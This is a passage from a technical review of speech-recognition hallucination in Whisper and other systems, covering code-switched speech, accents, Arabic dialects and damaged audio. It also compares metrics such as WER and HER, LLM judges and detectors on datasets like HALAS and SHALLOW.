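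AER suits a voice assistant better than WER because harmless changes in spelling don't affect it. When the team converted the Chinese characters in Gemini's transcripts, WER nearly halved but AER stayed at 5.9%. Excluding Whisper, mixing languages significantly raised WER in 63% of the team's comparisons with single-language speech, and AER in only 15%.

The errors that change answers are often in identifiers. Systems transcribed the computer names "host-2854" and "host-1375" correctly in all-English and all-French requests but garbled them in the mixed-language version, where one system wrote "host2win54". When mixing languages introduced an error in an identifier or similar detail, the answers got worse 44% of the time, compared with about 5% otherwise.

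AER is the wrong measure for a court reporter or a linguist because it counts a translation as correct. That is also why Whisper's AER on the European requests was so much lower than its WER.

### Similar scores on English and Yoruba

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, September 2026) tests whether WER predicts how speech recognisers behave when speakers switch between English and Yoruba. Okocha and Grant ran eleven systems on the same 2,000 short utterances, taken from a collection that averages 2.6 language switches per utterance. They tested Whisper large-v3 twice, once with its language set to English and once with automatic language detection.

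| System | WER | English words wrong | Yoruba words wrong | Switch-entry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 66.1% | 34.4% | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.2% | 32.9% | 97.5% | 66.8% |
| Whisper, set to English | 71.2% | 36.8% | 98.9% | 70.2% |
| Whisper, automatic | 74.8% | 46.0% | 96.6% | 73.0% |

Parakeet is a dedicated recogniser from NVIDIA, and Kimi-Audio is a general audio model that follows written instructions. Their WERs are statistically indistinguishable, but Kimi-Audio is about two points better where the speaker switches language, a small gap that is too consistent to be chance. More importantly, both systems get nearly every Yoruba word wrong. WER hides this failure, staying near 66% only because they recognise about two-thirds of the English.

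The switch-entry rate also hides part of this because it averages switches in both directions. The strong systems failed on 95% to 100% of switches into Yoruba and on 40% to 53% of switches into English. The two directions need separate scores whenever a model is much better at one language than the other.

Okocha and Grant also report that a system's rank on WER has almost no correlation with its rank on Yoruba words. This is weak evidence against WER, because the eight systems that transcribed normally all had Yoruba error rates between 96.6% and 99.4%, too close together for their ranking to mean much.

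One Yoruba-heavy clip shows how a loop can distort the comparison. Kimi-Audio repeated a short phrase over and over and had a WER of 4.39 (439%), while Parakeet wrote a short, wrong transcript and had a WER of 1.00. Neither recovered the switch, so a switch-entry score would treat them alike, although the loop would be much harder for a reader to correct. The study's overall WER is the mean over utterances, so if this clip is one of the 2,000, it alone adds 0.17 percentage points to the gap between the two systems, which is more than the whole gap of 0.13 points.

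The study sorts errors automatically by counting substitutions, deletions and insertions. Insertions made up about 10% of Whisper's errors and 65% of the errors from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general audio model. A related model, Qwen2-Audio, copied its written instructions into 32% of its transcripts, which is hallucination by the definition used here because the copied text is fluent but nobody spoke it. In a smaller test, a more direct instruction cut this rate from 33.7% to 0.2%, so prompt wording alone can greatly change a model's apparent hallucination rate.

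Counting edits cannot separate a mishearing from a fluent translation, so Okocha and Grant selected 100 utterances for people to label. The label categories are translation, English hallucination, missing or wrong Yoruba, collapse at the language boundary, and lost accent marks. They published before the labelling was finished, so there are no counts yet. The sample covers only the top five systems, which excludes Whisper, ranked sixth by WER. The English hallucination category may also be broad, since they apply the term to a Parakeet transcript in which most of the wrong words sound like what was said.

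### Scoring only substitutions

The Vaani benchmark also scores English words that speakers use inside Hindi sentences. Its references give each such word in both Latin and Devanagari script, and a system may use either, so the choice of script does not count as an error. The score counts only substitutions. Every system did worse on the English words than on the Hindi ones. Google's Chirp 3 had an error rate of 10.2% on Hindi words and 12.8% on English words, while Shrutam-HindiASR, an open model, had 12.8% and 28.3%.

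This score doesn't count dropped words. If a speaker says "kal meri meeting hai" ("I have a meeting tomorrow") and the system writes the Hindi without "meeting", the omission doesn't affect the score. A system that skips difficult English words can therefore score better than one that transcribes them with some errors. This matters especially for Whisper, which often leaves out speech that is not in the language it picked. Invented words don't count either, unless they replace words in the reference. The benchmark's ordinary WER counts omissions and insertions, but not separately for English words.

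The script confusion rate in *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* also ignores deletions and insertions, but the benchmark reports it beside MER, which counts both. The rate excludes hybrid words such as "phoneमा", an English noun with a Nepali ending, because they belong to neither script.

### Counting hallucinations directly

Two April 2026 papers from a team at the Chinese carmaker NIO give hallucination rates for mixed speech. The team builds recognisers that use a large language model as the decoder. In *NIM4-ASR*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) compared their model with six others on public test sets grouped by the kind of speech. The table shows four of the eight rows.

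| System | Mandarin | English | Mandarin-English conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.018% | 0.014% | 0.345% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.013% | 0.007% | 1.778% |
| NIM4-ASR, before reinforcement learning | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.261% |
| NIM4-ASR, after reinforcement learning | 0.002% | 0.007% | 0.261% |

Every system in the comparison has a hallucination rate on mixed speech more than 20 times its rate on English. The exact ratios are unreliable because the English rates depend on very few clips. Each English rate is either 0.007% or 0.014%, which is consistent with one or two hallucinated clips out of roughly 14,000.

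The type of recording also differs. The English sets contain audiobooks and parliamentary speeches, while the mixed sets, CS-Dialogue and ASCEND, contain spontaneous conversation. Many of the clips in the mixed sets are in only one language, including 67% of ASCEND's utterances, according to the comparison in *CoSE-E*. The figures show that these models hallucinate more on bilingual people's conversations, but not that switching languages is the cause.

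Reinforcement learning, a final round of training that rewards good transcripts, left the rate on mixed speech at 0.261% but lowered the average recognition error on the same speech from 8.39% to 8.08%. The reward penalised a transcript for length only if it was more than twice or less than half as long as the reference. This limit may have been too loose to affect the remaining cases.

*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a transcript as a hallucination only if it is more than 50% longer than the reference and shares no word with it. Its model's hallucination rates match those of NIM4-ASR before reinforcement learning, so the paper does not independently confirm the NIM4-ASR results. Without one of its training stages, the model had a hallucination rate of 0.356% on mixed speech.

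This rule misses many hallucinations. In the invented example, it does not count 谢谢观看 ("thanks for watching") when the phrase replaces the whole sentence, because the phrase is shorter than the reference. It also does not count the phrase when it is added to a correct transcript, because the rest of the transcript matches. It does count the phrase when it replaces a very short utterance such as 好的 ("OK").

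It handles translation inconsistently. "This deadline is Friday" is not flagged because it is shorter than the Chinese sentence and both contain "deadline". Most English translations of mixed sentences should also go unflagged, because they keep the embedded English words. A translation into Chinese can be flagged, however. If a speaker says "let's schedule a meeting" and the system writes 我们安排一个会议吧, four words become nine characters and nothing matches. These examples assume that the team measures length in Chinese characters and English words, as it does for its training reward.

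The published rates leave out most short hallucinations and may include some translations from English into Chinese, so the true rate of invented text could be higher or lower than 0.261%. The rule is still useful for comparing versions of one model on the same clips, as long as nobody reads the result as the share of transcripts with invented words.

Translation and repetition can account for a large share of a model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports an MER of 70.98% for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal on one mixed collection and attributes it to frequent translation and severe repetition, but does not give a rate for each.

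### No human-labelled set for mixed speech

There appears to be no published collection of code-switched speech in which people have marked the hallucinations and Whisper is one of the systems. The existing collections each lack something:

| Collection | Mixed speech | Includes Whisper | People marked hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALAS | No | Yes | Yes |
| English-Yoruba sample | Yes | Probably not | Unfinished |
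| NIO's comparison | Partly | No | No |
| Dictation taxonomy | Joined clips | Yes | No |

HALAS could not easily supply the missing labels, because Barański and colleagues discarded every clip tagged as foreign language and then, during annotation, excluded recordings that were mostly non-English.

The dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues comes closest to counting each kind of Whisper failure separately on speech that mixes two languages. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the Whisper model that the team ran itself each lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. OpenAI's hosted real-time Whisper lost it in at most 20%. The team's rules separate translated and romanised parts from the rest, but its narrow rule for invented text would miss a sentence added to an otherwise correct transcript.

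Anyone building the missing set could reuse most of the HALAS procedure, but not its sound-only test, which would count most translations as hallucinations. The annotators would need to understand both languages and have a separate label for translation, as Okocha and Grant's annotators do. The clips would also need to be chosen differently. Barański and colleagues picked the clips on which seven recognisers disagreed most. On mixed speech, this would mostly select clips that one system translated and another transcribed. A random sample would give a fairer estimate of the hallucination rate, but if hallucinations are as rare as they appear in NIO's figures, annotators would have to listen to thousands of clips to find a few dozen.

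## Accents, dialects, unfamiliar domains and damaged audio

Even speech in a single language can be unfamiliar to Whisper if the speaker has a strong accent or uses a dialect, the topic is specialised, or the microphone is poor. Atwany and colleagues tested whether such speech makes recognisers invent more text. They measured this with the hallucination error rate (HER), the share of clips whose transcripts a language-model judge labels as hallucinations.

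The judge, GPT-4o mini, compares the recogniser's output with the reference transcript, without access to the recording, and labels it "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" or "no error". Its instructions define a hallucination as fabricated content, invented context or a significant change of meaning. In one of its examples, advice to take paracetamol and rest for two days becomes advice to take amoxicillin and have surgery immediately. Mishearings, repetition loops and grammatical slips count as non-hallucination errors, though a mishearing that changes the meaning could fit either label.

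HER is calculated per clip and WER per word, so the two can differ widely. If every clip has twenty words and one is an invented detail, the WER is 5% but the HER can be 100%. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) uses "hallucination error rate" for a different measure, the number of unsupported tokens relative to the length of the reference, so its figures are not comparable with these.

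### Whisper on familiar and unfamiliar English

Atwany and colleagues took up to 1,000 clips from each of 13 English collections and ran more than 20 recognisers on them. Fourteen were versions of Whisper or smaller models distilled from it. The others included Meta's multilingual SeamlessM4T and two encoder-only models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper large-v3 had these rates on ten of the collections:

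| Collection | Speech | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| SPGISpeech | Company earnings calls | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| GLOBE | English in 164 accents | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| SLUE-VoxCeleb | Conversation from YouTube | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Supreme Court | Legal speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Primock57 | Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| AMI | Meetings, headset microphones | 23.4% | 10.1% |
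| BERSt | Phone recordings made at home | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial | Speech with noise designed to fool recognisers | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| ATCOsim | Air traffic control, non-native speakers | 65.3% | 17.6% |

WER alone would hide some large differences in HER. Whisper has the same WER on earnings calls and accented English, but its HER is about six times as high on accented English. The Supreme Court clips and the medical consultations both have a WER of about 19%, yet the HER is more than three times as high on the court clips. Clip length may be one reason, because a longer clip gives Whisper more chances to invent a detail. The contents of the court collection are also unclear, since the paper describes it as a mix of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube audio.

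The low rates are based on very few clips. An HER of 0.3% on LibriSpeech is three clips in a thousand, and 2.5% on GLOBE is 25 in a thousand.

An accent alone has little effect on Whisper's accuracy when the recording is clean. Its WER on GLOBE is about one point higher than on audiobooks. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five recognisers on 2,400 sentences read aloud by 24 people with six first languages between them. Whisper's match error rate, a version of WER that also counts inserted words in the denominator, was 5.4%, close to the error rate of human transcribers. The study did not count hallucinations.

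Small models hallucinate much more on accented speech. Whisper tiny had an HER of 50.6% on GLOBE, twenty times that of large-v3. The advantage of larger models disappears beyond a certain size. The HERs of large-v3 and the smaller large-v3-turbo were within two points of each other on all 13 collections.

### Does distance from audiobooks predict hallucination?

Atwany and colleagues also measured how far each collection is from LibriSpeech, using a formula they call central moment discrepancy (CMD):

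CMD = (1/*L*) ∑ ‖ mean(*h*ˢₗ) − mean(*h*ᵗₗ) ‖²

Here *L* is the number of layers in a neural network, and *h*ˢₗ and *h*ᵗₗ are the vectors that layer *l* produces for the source collection (LibriSpeech) and the target collection. The calculation averages each collection's vectors at each layer, squares the length of the difference between the two averages, and then averages the results over the layers. The original CMD also compares how the vectors spread around their averages. The formula here leaves that out, so two collections with the same average at every layer have a distance of zero even if one is far more varied.

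The team then subtracted each model's HER on LibriSpeech from its HER on the other collections and compared the increase with the distance. The paper's summary gives a correlation of 0.91 but doesn't name the model. If the relation is linear, distance would account for about 83% of the variation in HER. WER also rose with distance, with an only slightly weaker correlation.

These results are good evidence that recognisers do worse on speech unlike audiobooks, but weaker evidence about hallucination. Each model contributes only about a dozen data points, one per collection, and the collections differ in noise, vocabulary and also number of speakers. Because WER rises almost as steadily as HER, the results may mostly show that difficult audio produces more errors of every kind.

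The distance also does not measure how far a recording is from Whisper's training data. Whisper learned from web audio, so a YouTube conversation may be more familiar to it than an audiobook, even though the formula places the conversation further away. The air traffic recordings are an outlier because models often write "23" where the reference has "two three", which inflates the WER without making the transcript less useful.

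### Damaged recordings

Adversarial noise, a signal computed to make a recogniser fail, produced the highest HER for nearly every model. Whisper large-v3's rate of 49.8% with this noise measures its response to a deliberate attack and is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary background noise.

Atwany and colleagues also made milder changes to 1,000 clips from their collections, altering the speed by up to 10%, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones, or adding faint white noise. Changing speed or pitch raised both WER and HER by about 242% for Whisper and SeamlessM4T, and white noise raised them by about 142%. These are large effects for such small changes, since two speakers' voices can easily differ in pitch by more than two semitones. The pitch-shifting software may have left artefacts that caused some of the errors.

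For wav2vec 2.0, HER rose by only 50%, but a model that starts with a high rate has less room for a large relative increase. Another test on 1,000 clips gives the rates themselves:

| Damage | Whisper large-v3, WER | Whisper large-v3, HER | wav2vec 2.0, WER | wav2vec 2.0, HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 17.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 9.9% |
| Reverberation | 21.2% | 8.3% | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| Cross-lingual noise | 22.9% | 12.3% | 53.3% | 25.6% |
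| Echo | 32.7% | 12.8% | 83.6% | 39.5% |
| Pub noise | 36.3% | 23.6% | 52.6% | 30.1% |

Whisper had the lower HER under every kind of damage. Its HER was highest relative to its WER for pub noise and cross-lingual noise, which presumably both contain other people's voices. These voices may cause Whisper to invent text. Whisper may also have transcribed words that background speakers said, which GPT-4o mini would label as invented because they are missing from the reference.

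### Checking the judge against people

To validate the judge, Atwany and colleagues compared its labels with the human labels on their 500 reviewed transcripts. They had shuffled 50 of these to create artificial hallucinations. The table shows how often each pair of labellers agreed.

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.71 |
| People and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| People and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
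| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |

The team calls 0.60 good agreement, and it is not far below the agreement between two people, but these figures are not corrected for chance. If people had labelled 60% of the transcripts as hallucinations, a judge that always answered "hallucination" would also score 0.60. The two language models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a second model giving the same label is not independent evidence that the label is right.

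A bigger problem is that all 500 transcripts came from output with a WER above 60%, whereas most of Whisper's transcripts are far more accurate. The paper warns that a low WER can conceal a dangerous hallucination, but this warning depends on labels for low-WER transcripts, which the annotators never checked.

The annotators probably did not listen to the recordings either. The paper estimates that a person needs ten minutes to label 50 examples, or 12 seconds each, but assumes that a clip lasts about 20 seconds. In one example, the reference is "another dog secretary show" and the wav2vec 2.0 output is "i love her dog's secretary show". The human and the judge both labelled this a hallucination, but "another" and "i love her" sound alike, so it looks like a mishearing. In another example, from a meeting, the reference is "yeah" and the HuBERT output is "in a handsome coat". Those words may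 be invented, or a microphone may have picked up somebody else in the room.

Garbled output is the most likely source of false labels. HuBERT's HER was 100% on adversarial noise, but HuBERT labels each frame of audio with a letter, so it is unlikely to have invented a fluent sentence for every clip. More likely, the judge labelled words as fabricated because they were absent from the reference. The team acknowledges that most of the judge's false alarms come from mishearings and minor repetition.

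HER also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. A second version of the prompt gives mishearings, loops and grammatical errors their own labels. On the same transcripts, it raised Whisper large-v3's HER from 7.9% to 13.4% for the YouTube conversations and lowered it from 17.6% to 13.1% for air traffic control. The judge's confidence ratings do not help identify unreliable labels, because they averaged 9.8 out of 10 for its hallucination labels.

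HER is still useful for finding large differences, but a gap of two or three points between models is too small to trust. The team puts its cost at about $78 for a million clips, compared with about $30,000 for human annotators.

### Do encoder-only models hallucinate less?

Atwany and colleagues conclude that encoder-only models are less prone to hallucination relative to their overall errors. They base this on HER divided by WER. On accented English the ratio is 0.30 for HuBERT and 0.74 for Whisper large-v3, which seems to favour HuBERT. The rates behind the ratios do not:

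| Model, on GLOBE | WER | HER | HER / WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.74 |
| HuBERT | 23.4% | 7.1% | 0.30 |

HuBERT's transcripts received the hallucination label nearly three times as often, but its ratio is lower because it made about seven times as many word errors. HuBERT had a higher HER than Whisper large-v3 on nine of the 13 collections, and wav2vec 2.0 did on ten. The ratio describes the mixture of errors a model makes, but people reading the transcripts will care more about how many contain invented text.

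HuBERT was an exception, with an HER of 2.4% on the YouTube conversations compared with Whisper's 7.9%, and it also did better on air traffic control. Wang and colleagues found, using city sounds, that encoder-only models output far less text than Whisper when the audio is only noise. The encoder-only design may well reduce invented text when nobody is speaking, without helping much on difficult speech.

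The models also differ in size and training data, so it is hard to attribute differences in their results to design. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. The researchers trained recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages and found that Whisper small tended to beat MMS, an encoder-only model, on Afro-Asiatic languages, while MMS tended to win on Bantu ones. This pattern, which suggested that each decoder design suited certain languages, disappeared when they attached both kinds of decoder to the same pretrained encoder. The decoder built on a language model then had the lower WER on 18 of the 19 languages. They did not measure hallucination, but repeating the experiment with a count of invented text would be a fairer test of the claim about encoder-only models.

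### Arabic accents and dialects

An accent changes how words sound, while a dialect can also change the words and the grammar. Arabic speakers, for example, use Modern Standard Arabic for news and education and a regional dialect in conversation. In *Context-Aware Whisper for Arabic ASR Under Linguistic Varieties*, Talafha, Abu Alhassan and Abdul-Mageed (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on both. Its WER was 9.2% on Standard Arabic with an Egyptian accent and 35.9% on Egyptian dialect. Some of that gap comes from the recordings, since the accented set is read speech and the dialect set is broadcast speech. WER averaged 57.5% over seven dialect sets and 15.8% over two Standard Arabic sets.

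Many of these errors are probably not hallucinations. On Jordanian speech, Whisper had a word error rate of 40.8% but a character error rate of 13.6%, so many of its wrong words must be only a letter or two away from the reference. On Moroccan speech the character error rate was 45.1%, so more of the text could be invented. The study does not give a hallucination rate for either dialect.

The team tried to help Whisper by prompting it with a SeamlessM4T transcript of each clip, placed where Whisper normally receives the text of the previous window. They also tried the same words in reverse order. The table shows the WER for these two prompts and for a third method that adds audio.

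| Speech | Whisper alone | Prompt in order | Prompt reversed | Similar sentence in a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic, read aloud | 15.6% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Standard Arabic, broadcast | 16.0% | 47.6% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Standard Arabic, Egyptian accent | 9.2% | 17.3% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Egyptian | 35.9% | 63.5% | 31.1% | 34.2% |
| Jordanian | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 35.0% |
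| Palestinian | 50.4% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| Emirati | 55.0% | 49.1% | 49.0% | 47.9% |
| Yemeni | 62.5% | 60.7% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Algerian | 78.6% | 77.8% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| Moroccan | 79.2% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 73.7% |

The prompt in its normal order tripled the WER on broadcast Standard Arabic and nearly doubled it on Egyptian dialect. Whisper often wrote nothing, continued the prompt, or produced a stock phrase such as "subscribe to the channel" or "Translated by Nancy Kangar". In one clip the speaker broke off after "it also gave the whole process a kind of", and Whisper wrote the Arabic for "many hospitals in".

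This makes sense because the prompt normally holds the previous window's text. If it holds the current sentence instead, the decoder may treat that sentence as finished and move on to what comes next. Reversing the words keeps the vocabulary but leaves no sentence to continue. Talafha and colleagues suggest that Whisper then treats the prompt as a loose collection of words.

They also examined 30 clips on which reversing the prompt had turned an entirely wrong transcript into a perfect one. Sixteen were unfinished utterances, six were conversations between several people, four had background music and four had an interpreter or voice-over. Because the team picked clips that the reversed prompt repaired, the sample covers only hallucinations that the original prompt provoked. It cannot show how often Whisper invents text on Arabic without a prompt, or whether dialect makes this more likely.

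The third method supplies context as sound as well as text. The team searched 500,000 transcripts for a sentence that shared many letter sequences with the first-pass transcript. A speech synthesiser then read that sentence in a copy of the speaker's voice, and the team placed this audio before the clip, with a second of silence between them. When they used the original recording of the similar sentence instead, Whisper often transcribed only one of the two speakers.

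The paper reports that the cloned-voice method averages a WER of 52.2% on dialects, a 9% relative improvement on Whisper alone. That average covers only the five sets the team collected. Including the two public dialect sets raises it to 52.7%, slightly worse than the 52.4% for the reversed prompt, which needs no voice cloning. Neither method makes Whisper usable on Algerian or Moroccan speech, where it still gets about seven words in ten wrong.

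### Hallucination counts beyond English

A few studies besides the Swiss German one count hallucinations on dialects or other unfamiliar speech, but they use different rules. Under Xie and colleagues' strict rule, every recogniser they compared hallucinated at least four times as often on Chinese dialects as on Mandarin, but the rates were still below 0.4%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) labels a transcript by combining its WER with a score for lost meaning. Two recognisers built on language models, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, had consistently low rates on parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20% on noisier phone calls.

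The most extreme figures come from Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, a collection in which people describe pictures in African languages. The team sorted Whisper large-v3's transcripts for two languages, Amharic and Malagasy, by type of failure:

| Failure | Amharic (3,420 clips) | Malagasy (2,290 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 49.2% | 76.8% |
| Wrong script | 50.8% | 16.5% |
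| Other | 0.1% | 6.8% |

Every transcript fell into one of the failure categories. For Malagasy, the hallucination category includes gibberish as well as fluent text with the wrong content, so the rate of fluent hallucination must be lower than 76.8%.

When a Malagasy speaker describes men in black uniforms, Whisper writes in fluent English, "Hello, my name is Lela. I am from Aminah, in the Banyanbani region." Nobody in the recording introduces themselves, but the names seem to come from the audio. "Lela" resembles *lehilahy* ("man"), "Aminah" part of *fanamiana* ("uniform"), and "Banyanbani" *ambony ambany* ("top and bottom"). In another clip, *Maro karazany* ("many kinds") becomes "Bonjour, je m'appelle Marika Khazan". Whisper appears to have transcribed unfamiliar sounds as names and added an introduction around them. A single label for the whole transcript cannot distinguish these two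 errors.

Whisper chose the language itself in these tests, but a wrong language token is not the only cause of the problem. When Olufemi and colleagues set the language by hand on their version of the same collection, large-v3 still had a WER of 100.8% on Malagasy and 117.3% on Amharic.

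## Detecting hallucinations with and without a reference transcript

Researchers who compare speech recognisers usually have a reference transcript for every clip, so a program can look for hallucinations by comparing the recogniser's output with the reference. A hospital that uses Whisper to write up consultations has only the recording and Whisper's output, and it needs to know which transcripts somebody should check. Most published detectors suit research, and several are nearly useless without a reference.

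### HALAS and the F1 score

HALAS, a dataset by Barański and colleagues, has the human labels needed to test detectors both with and without a reference transcript. Its recordings come from Earnings-22, which contains 119 hours of company conference calls in English with speakers from 27 countries, split into 57,390 short segments. HALAS includes the 3,611 segments on which seven recognisers disagreed most. Annotators marked a hallucination in 858 (23.8%) of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of these segments.

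Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used the large-v3 transcripts to compare detectors. They trained on 2,866 clips and tested on 745 clips from other calls. Hallucinations are rarer in the test clips, where the published scores imply that about 115 of the 745 transcripts contain one.

Three numbers describe how well a detector does:

- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hallucination.
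- Recall is the share of hallucinated transcripts that the detector flags.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 82 test transcripts, and about 41 of them contained a hallucination, a precision of 50.0%. It caught 41 of the 115 transcripts with hallucinations, a recall of 35.7%, and its F1 was 41.6%. It classified 84.5% of the transcripts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 27%, so a detector needs to beat that figure to be worth running.

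### Why 23.8% here and about 1% elsewhere

The aphasia study found invented text in only 1.4% of its transcripts. Most of the gap arises because Barański and colleagues picked the hardest segments. If the segments they left out contained no hallucinations, the 858 would be about 1.5% of Earnings-22. The true rate under their definition is presumably higher, because some of the easier segments must contain hallucinations too.

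The aphasia study counted invented phrases and sentences, while HALAS counts any word with no basis in the audio. Ten short phrases account for 59% of large-v3's marked hallucinations, and the most common across the seven recognisers include "you", "okay" and "thank you".

The measured hallucination rate depends on the counting rule, even for the same calls. Zolkepli found repetition loops or words transcribed over non-speech in only 0.39% of Earnings-22 clips, but that count excludes errors such as a stray "okay" inserted in the middle of someone's sentence.

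### The Frieske-Shi rule

Frieske and Shi proposed an early rule for finding hallucinations when the reference is known. A transcript must meet three conditions:

- Its word error rate (WER) is above 30%.
- Its cosine similarity to the reference is below 0.2.
- Its perplexity is below 200.

Cosine similarity compares meaning. A program turns each text into a vector, **o** for the output and **r** for the reference, and calculates

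cos(**o**, **r**) = **o** · **r** / (‖**o**‖ ‖**r**‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Perplexity measures fluency. If a language model gives an *n*-word sentence the probability *P*, then

perplexity = (1 / *P*)^(1/*n*)

A five-word sentence to which a language model gives a probability of one in 100,000 has a perplexity of 10, as if the model had chosen each word from ten equally likely ones. Frieske and Shi used Flan-T5 Small, a language model from Google.

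The WER condition removes good transcripts. The similarity condition removes most mishearings and loops, because they keep much of what the speaker said, and the perplexity condition removes strings of nonsense. Frieske and Shi found similarity much more useful than perplexity.

When Atwany and colleagues tested the rule on their 500 reviewed transcripts, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.00, against 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. Of the six labelled examples printed in the paper, people called five hallucinations and the rule flagged none. One of the five was "Thank you." as the transcript of "ripped ocean jumper".

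The rule's agreement of exactly zero with the annotators is odd, because both gave the sixth example the same label. But its agreement with the two language-model judges was also very low, at 0.10 and 0.14. The most likely explanation is that the rule flagged almost nothing in a set where the others flagged most transcripts.

The WER condition cannot be responsible, because the team reviewed only transcripts with a WER above 60%, so the rest must have failed the similarity or perplexity condition. Frieske and Shi chose both thresholds from the errors of small recognisers trained on audiobooks, some of them with deliberately mismatched transcripts, and they list this as a limitation. A threshold that suits whole audiobook sentences may be wrong for short phrases. A two-word output fails the perplexity condition if the language model gives it a probability below one in 40,000, while a five-word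 output fails only below one in 320 billion.

The rule may still be useful for its original purpose, which was to find out which of several models is most prone to hallucination. Frieske and Shi took clips that a model transcribed well, added a second of noise at the start, and counted the new hallucinations. A rule that misses most hallucinations can still rank models if it misses a similar share for each.

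### SHALLOW's four scores

SHALLOW, the benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, gives each transcript four scores instead of a yes-or-no label. It computes all four by comparing the output with the reference, without using the audio.

- The lexical score is 0.5 times the share of inserted words, plus 0.3 times the share of substituted words, plus 0.2 times the share of deleted words. Insertions count most because they usually have the least basis in the audio.
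- The phonetic score converts both texts into codes for their pronunciation and averages three measures of how far the codes differ. A low score means that the texts sound alike.
- The morphological score covers form. It gives a weight of 0.4 to changes in sentence structure and 0.6 to errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation.
- The semantic score covers meaning. A quarter of it compares stretches of one to three words, and the rest compares whole sentences, partly by using a language model to check whether the output contradicts the reference.

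The benchmark includes made-up examples of each kind of error. In the first one below, three of the output's eight words are insertions, so the lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8, or 0.19.

| Reference | Change in the output | Lexical | Phonetic | Morphological | Semantic | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are playing chess outside | Adds "with magical stones" at the end | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
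| I went to the retirement party | "bent" for "went" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| They sing together every morning | "sings" for "sing" and "mornings" for "morning" | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| He painted the fence | "destroyed" for "painted" | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| They joined us for dinner | "came over to eat with us" for "joined us for dinner" | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 1.20 |

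The semantic score is the most useful addition to WER. It is high for the destroyed fence, where only one word is wrong, and low for the dinner invitation, where almost every word differs but the meaning stays the same. In a test on medical speech, a recogniser turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck". The WER was only 0.16, but the semantic score was 0.61.

No single score identifies hallucinations. The transcript with the magical stones contains the clearest invention in the table, yet it has a lower lexical score than the harmless paraphrase. "Bent" for "went" is a recognition error by the definition used here, and its very low phonetic score is good evidence for that. Koudounas and colleagues set no threshold for calling a transcript hallucinated.

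The scores were tested on 1,050 sentence pairs written by GPT-4o, most with one intended kind of error. Each score responded to the error it was meant to measure, but the test does not show how well the scores match what people mark as hallucinations in real transcripts. On real speech, the four scores rise and fall together when the WER is between 10% and 30%, so they add the most information when transcripts are poor. The benchmark covers only English.

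*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* checks a rule that uses the semantic score against human labels. The team annotated 1,950 English and German transcripts of parliamentary speeches and found 142 hallucinations. The rule labels a transcript as hallucinated if its WER and semantic score add up to more than 0.7. Its precision was 97.9% and its recall was 44.3%, so it found about 63 of the 142 with almost no false alarms. The team chose this trade-off because they wanted clean examples for training another detector, but anyone using the rule to count hallucinations would get less than half the true number.

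### Language-model judges and text features

Jasiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on HALAS, using the prompt behind Atwany and colleagues' hallucination error rate (HER). Both had an F1 of about 41%, but they would give different hallucination rates for the same transcripts. GPT-4o mini's recall of 62.6% and precision of 30.1% imply that it flagged about 240 of the 745 transcripts, or 32%. Gemini flagged about 82, or 11%, and people marked about 15%.

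Some of the disagreement with human annotators comes from different definitions, because the prompt is meant to find serious inventions, while the HALAS annotators also marked words such as "the".

Switching to the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash raised F1 to 49.3%. Adding a list of Whisper's stock phrases to the prompt raised it to 56.2%, and ten labelled examples from HALAS raised it to 58.7%.

A method that needs much less computation did slightly better. Jasiński and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the human label from WER, character error rate and several other comparisons with the reference. Its F1 was 62.8%, with a recall of 74.1% and a precision of 54.4%, so nearly half of its flags were wrong even with the correct text available.

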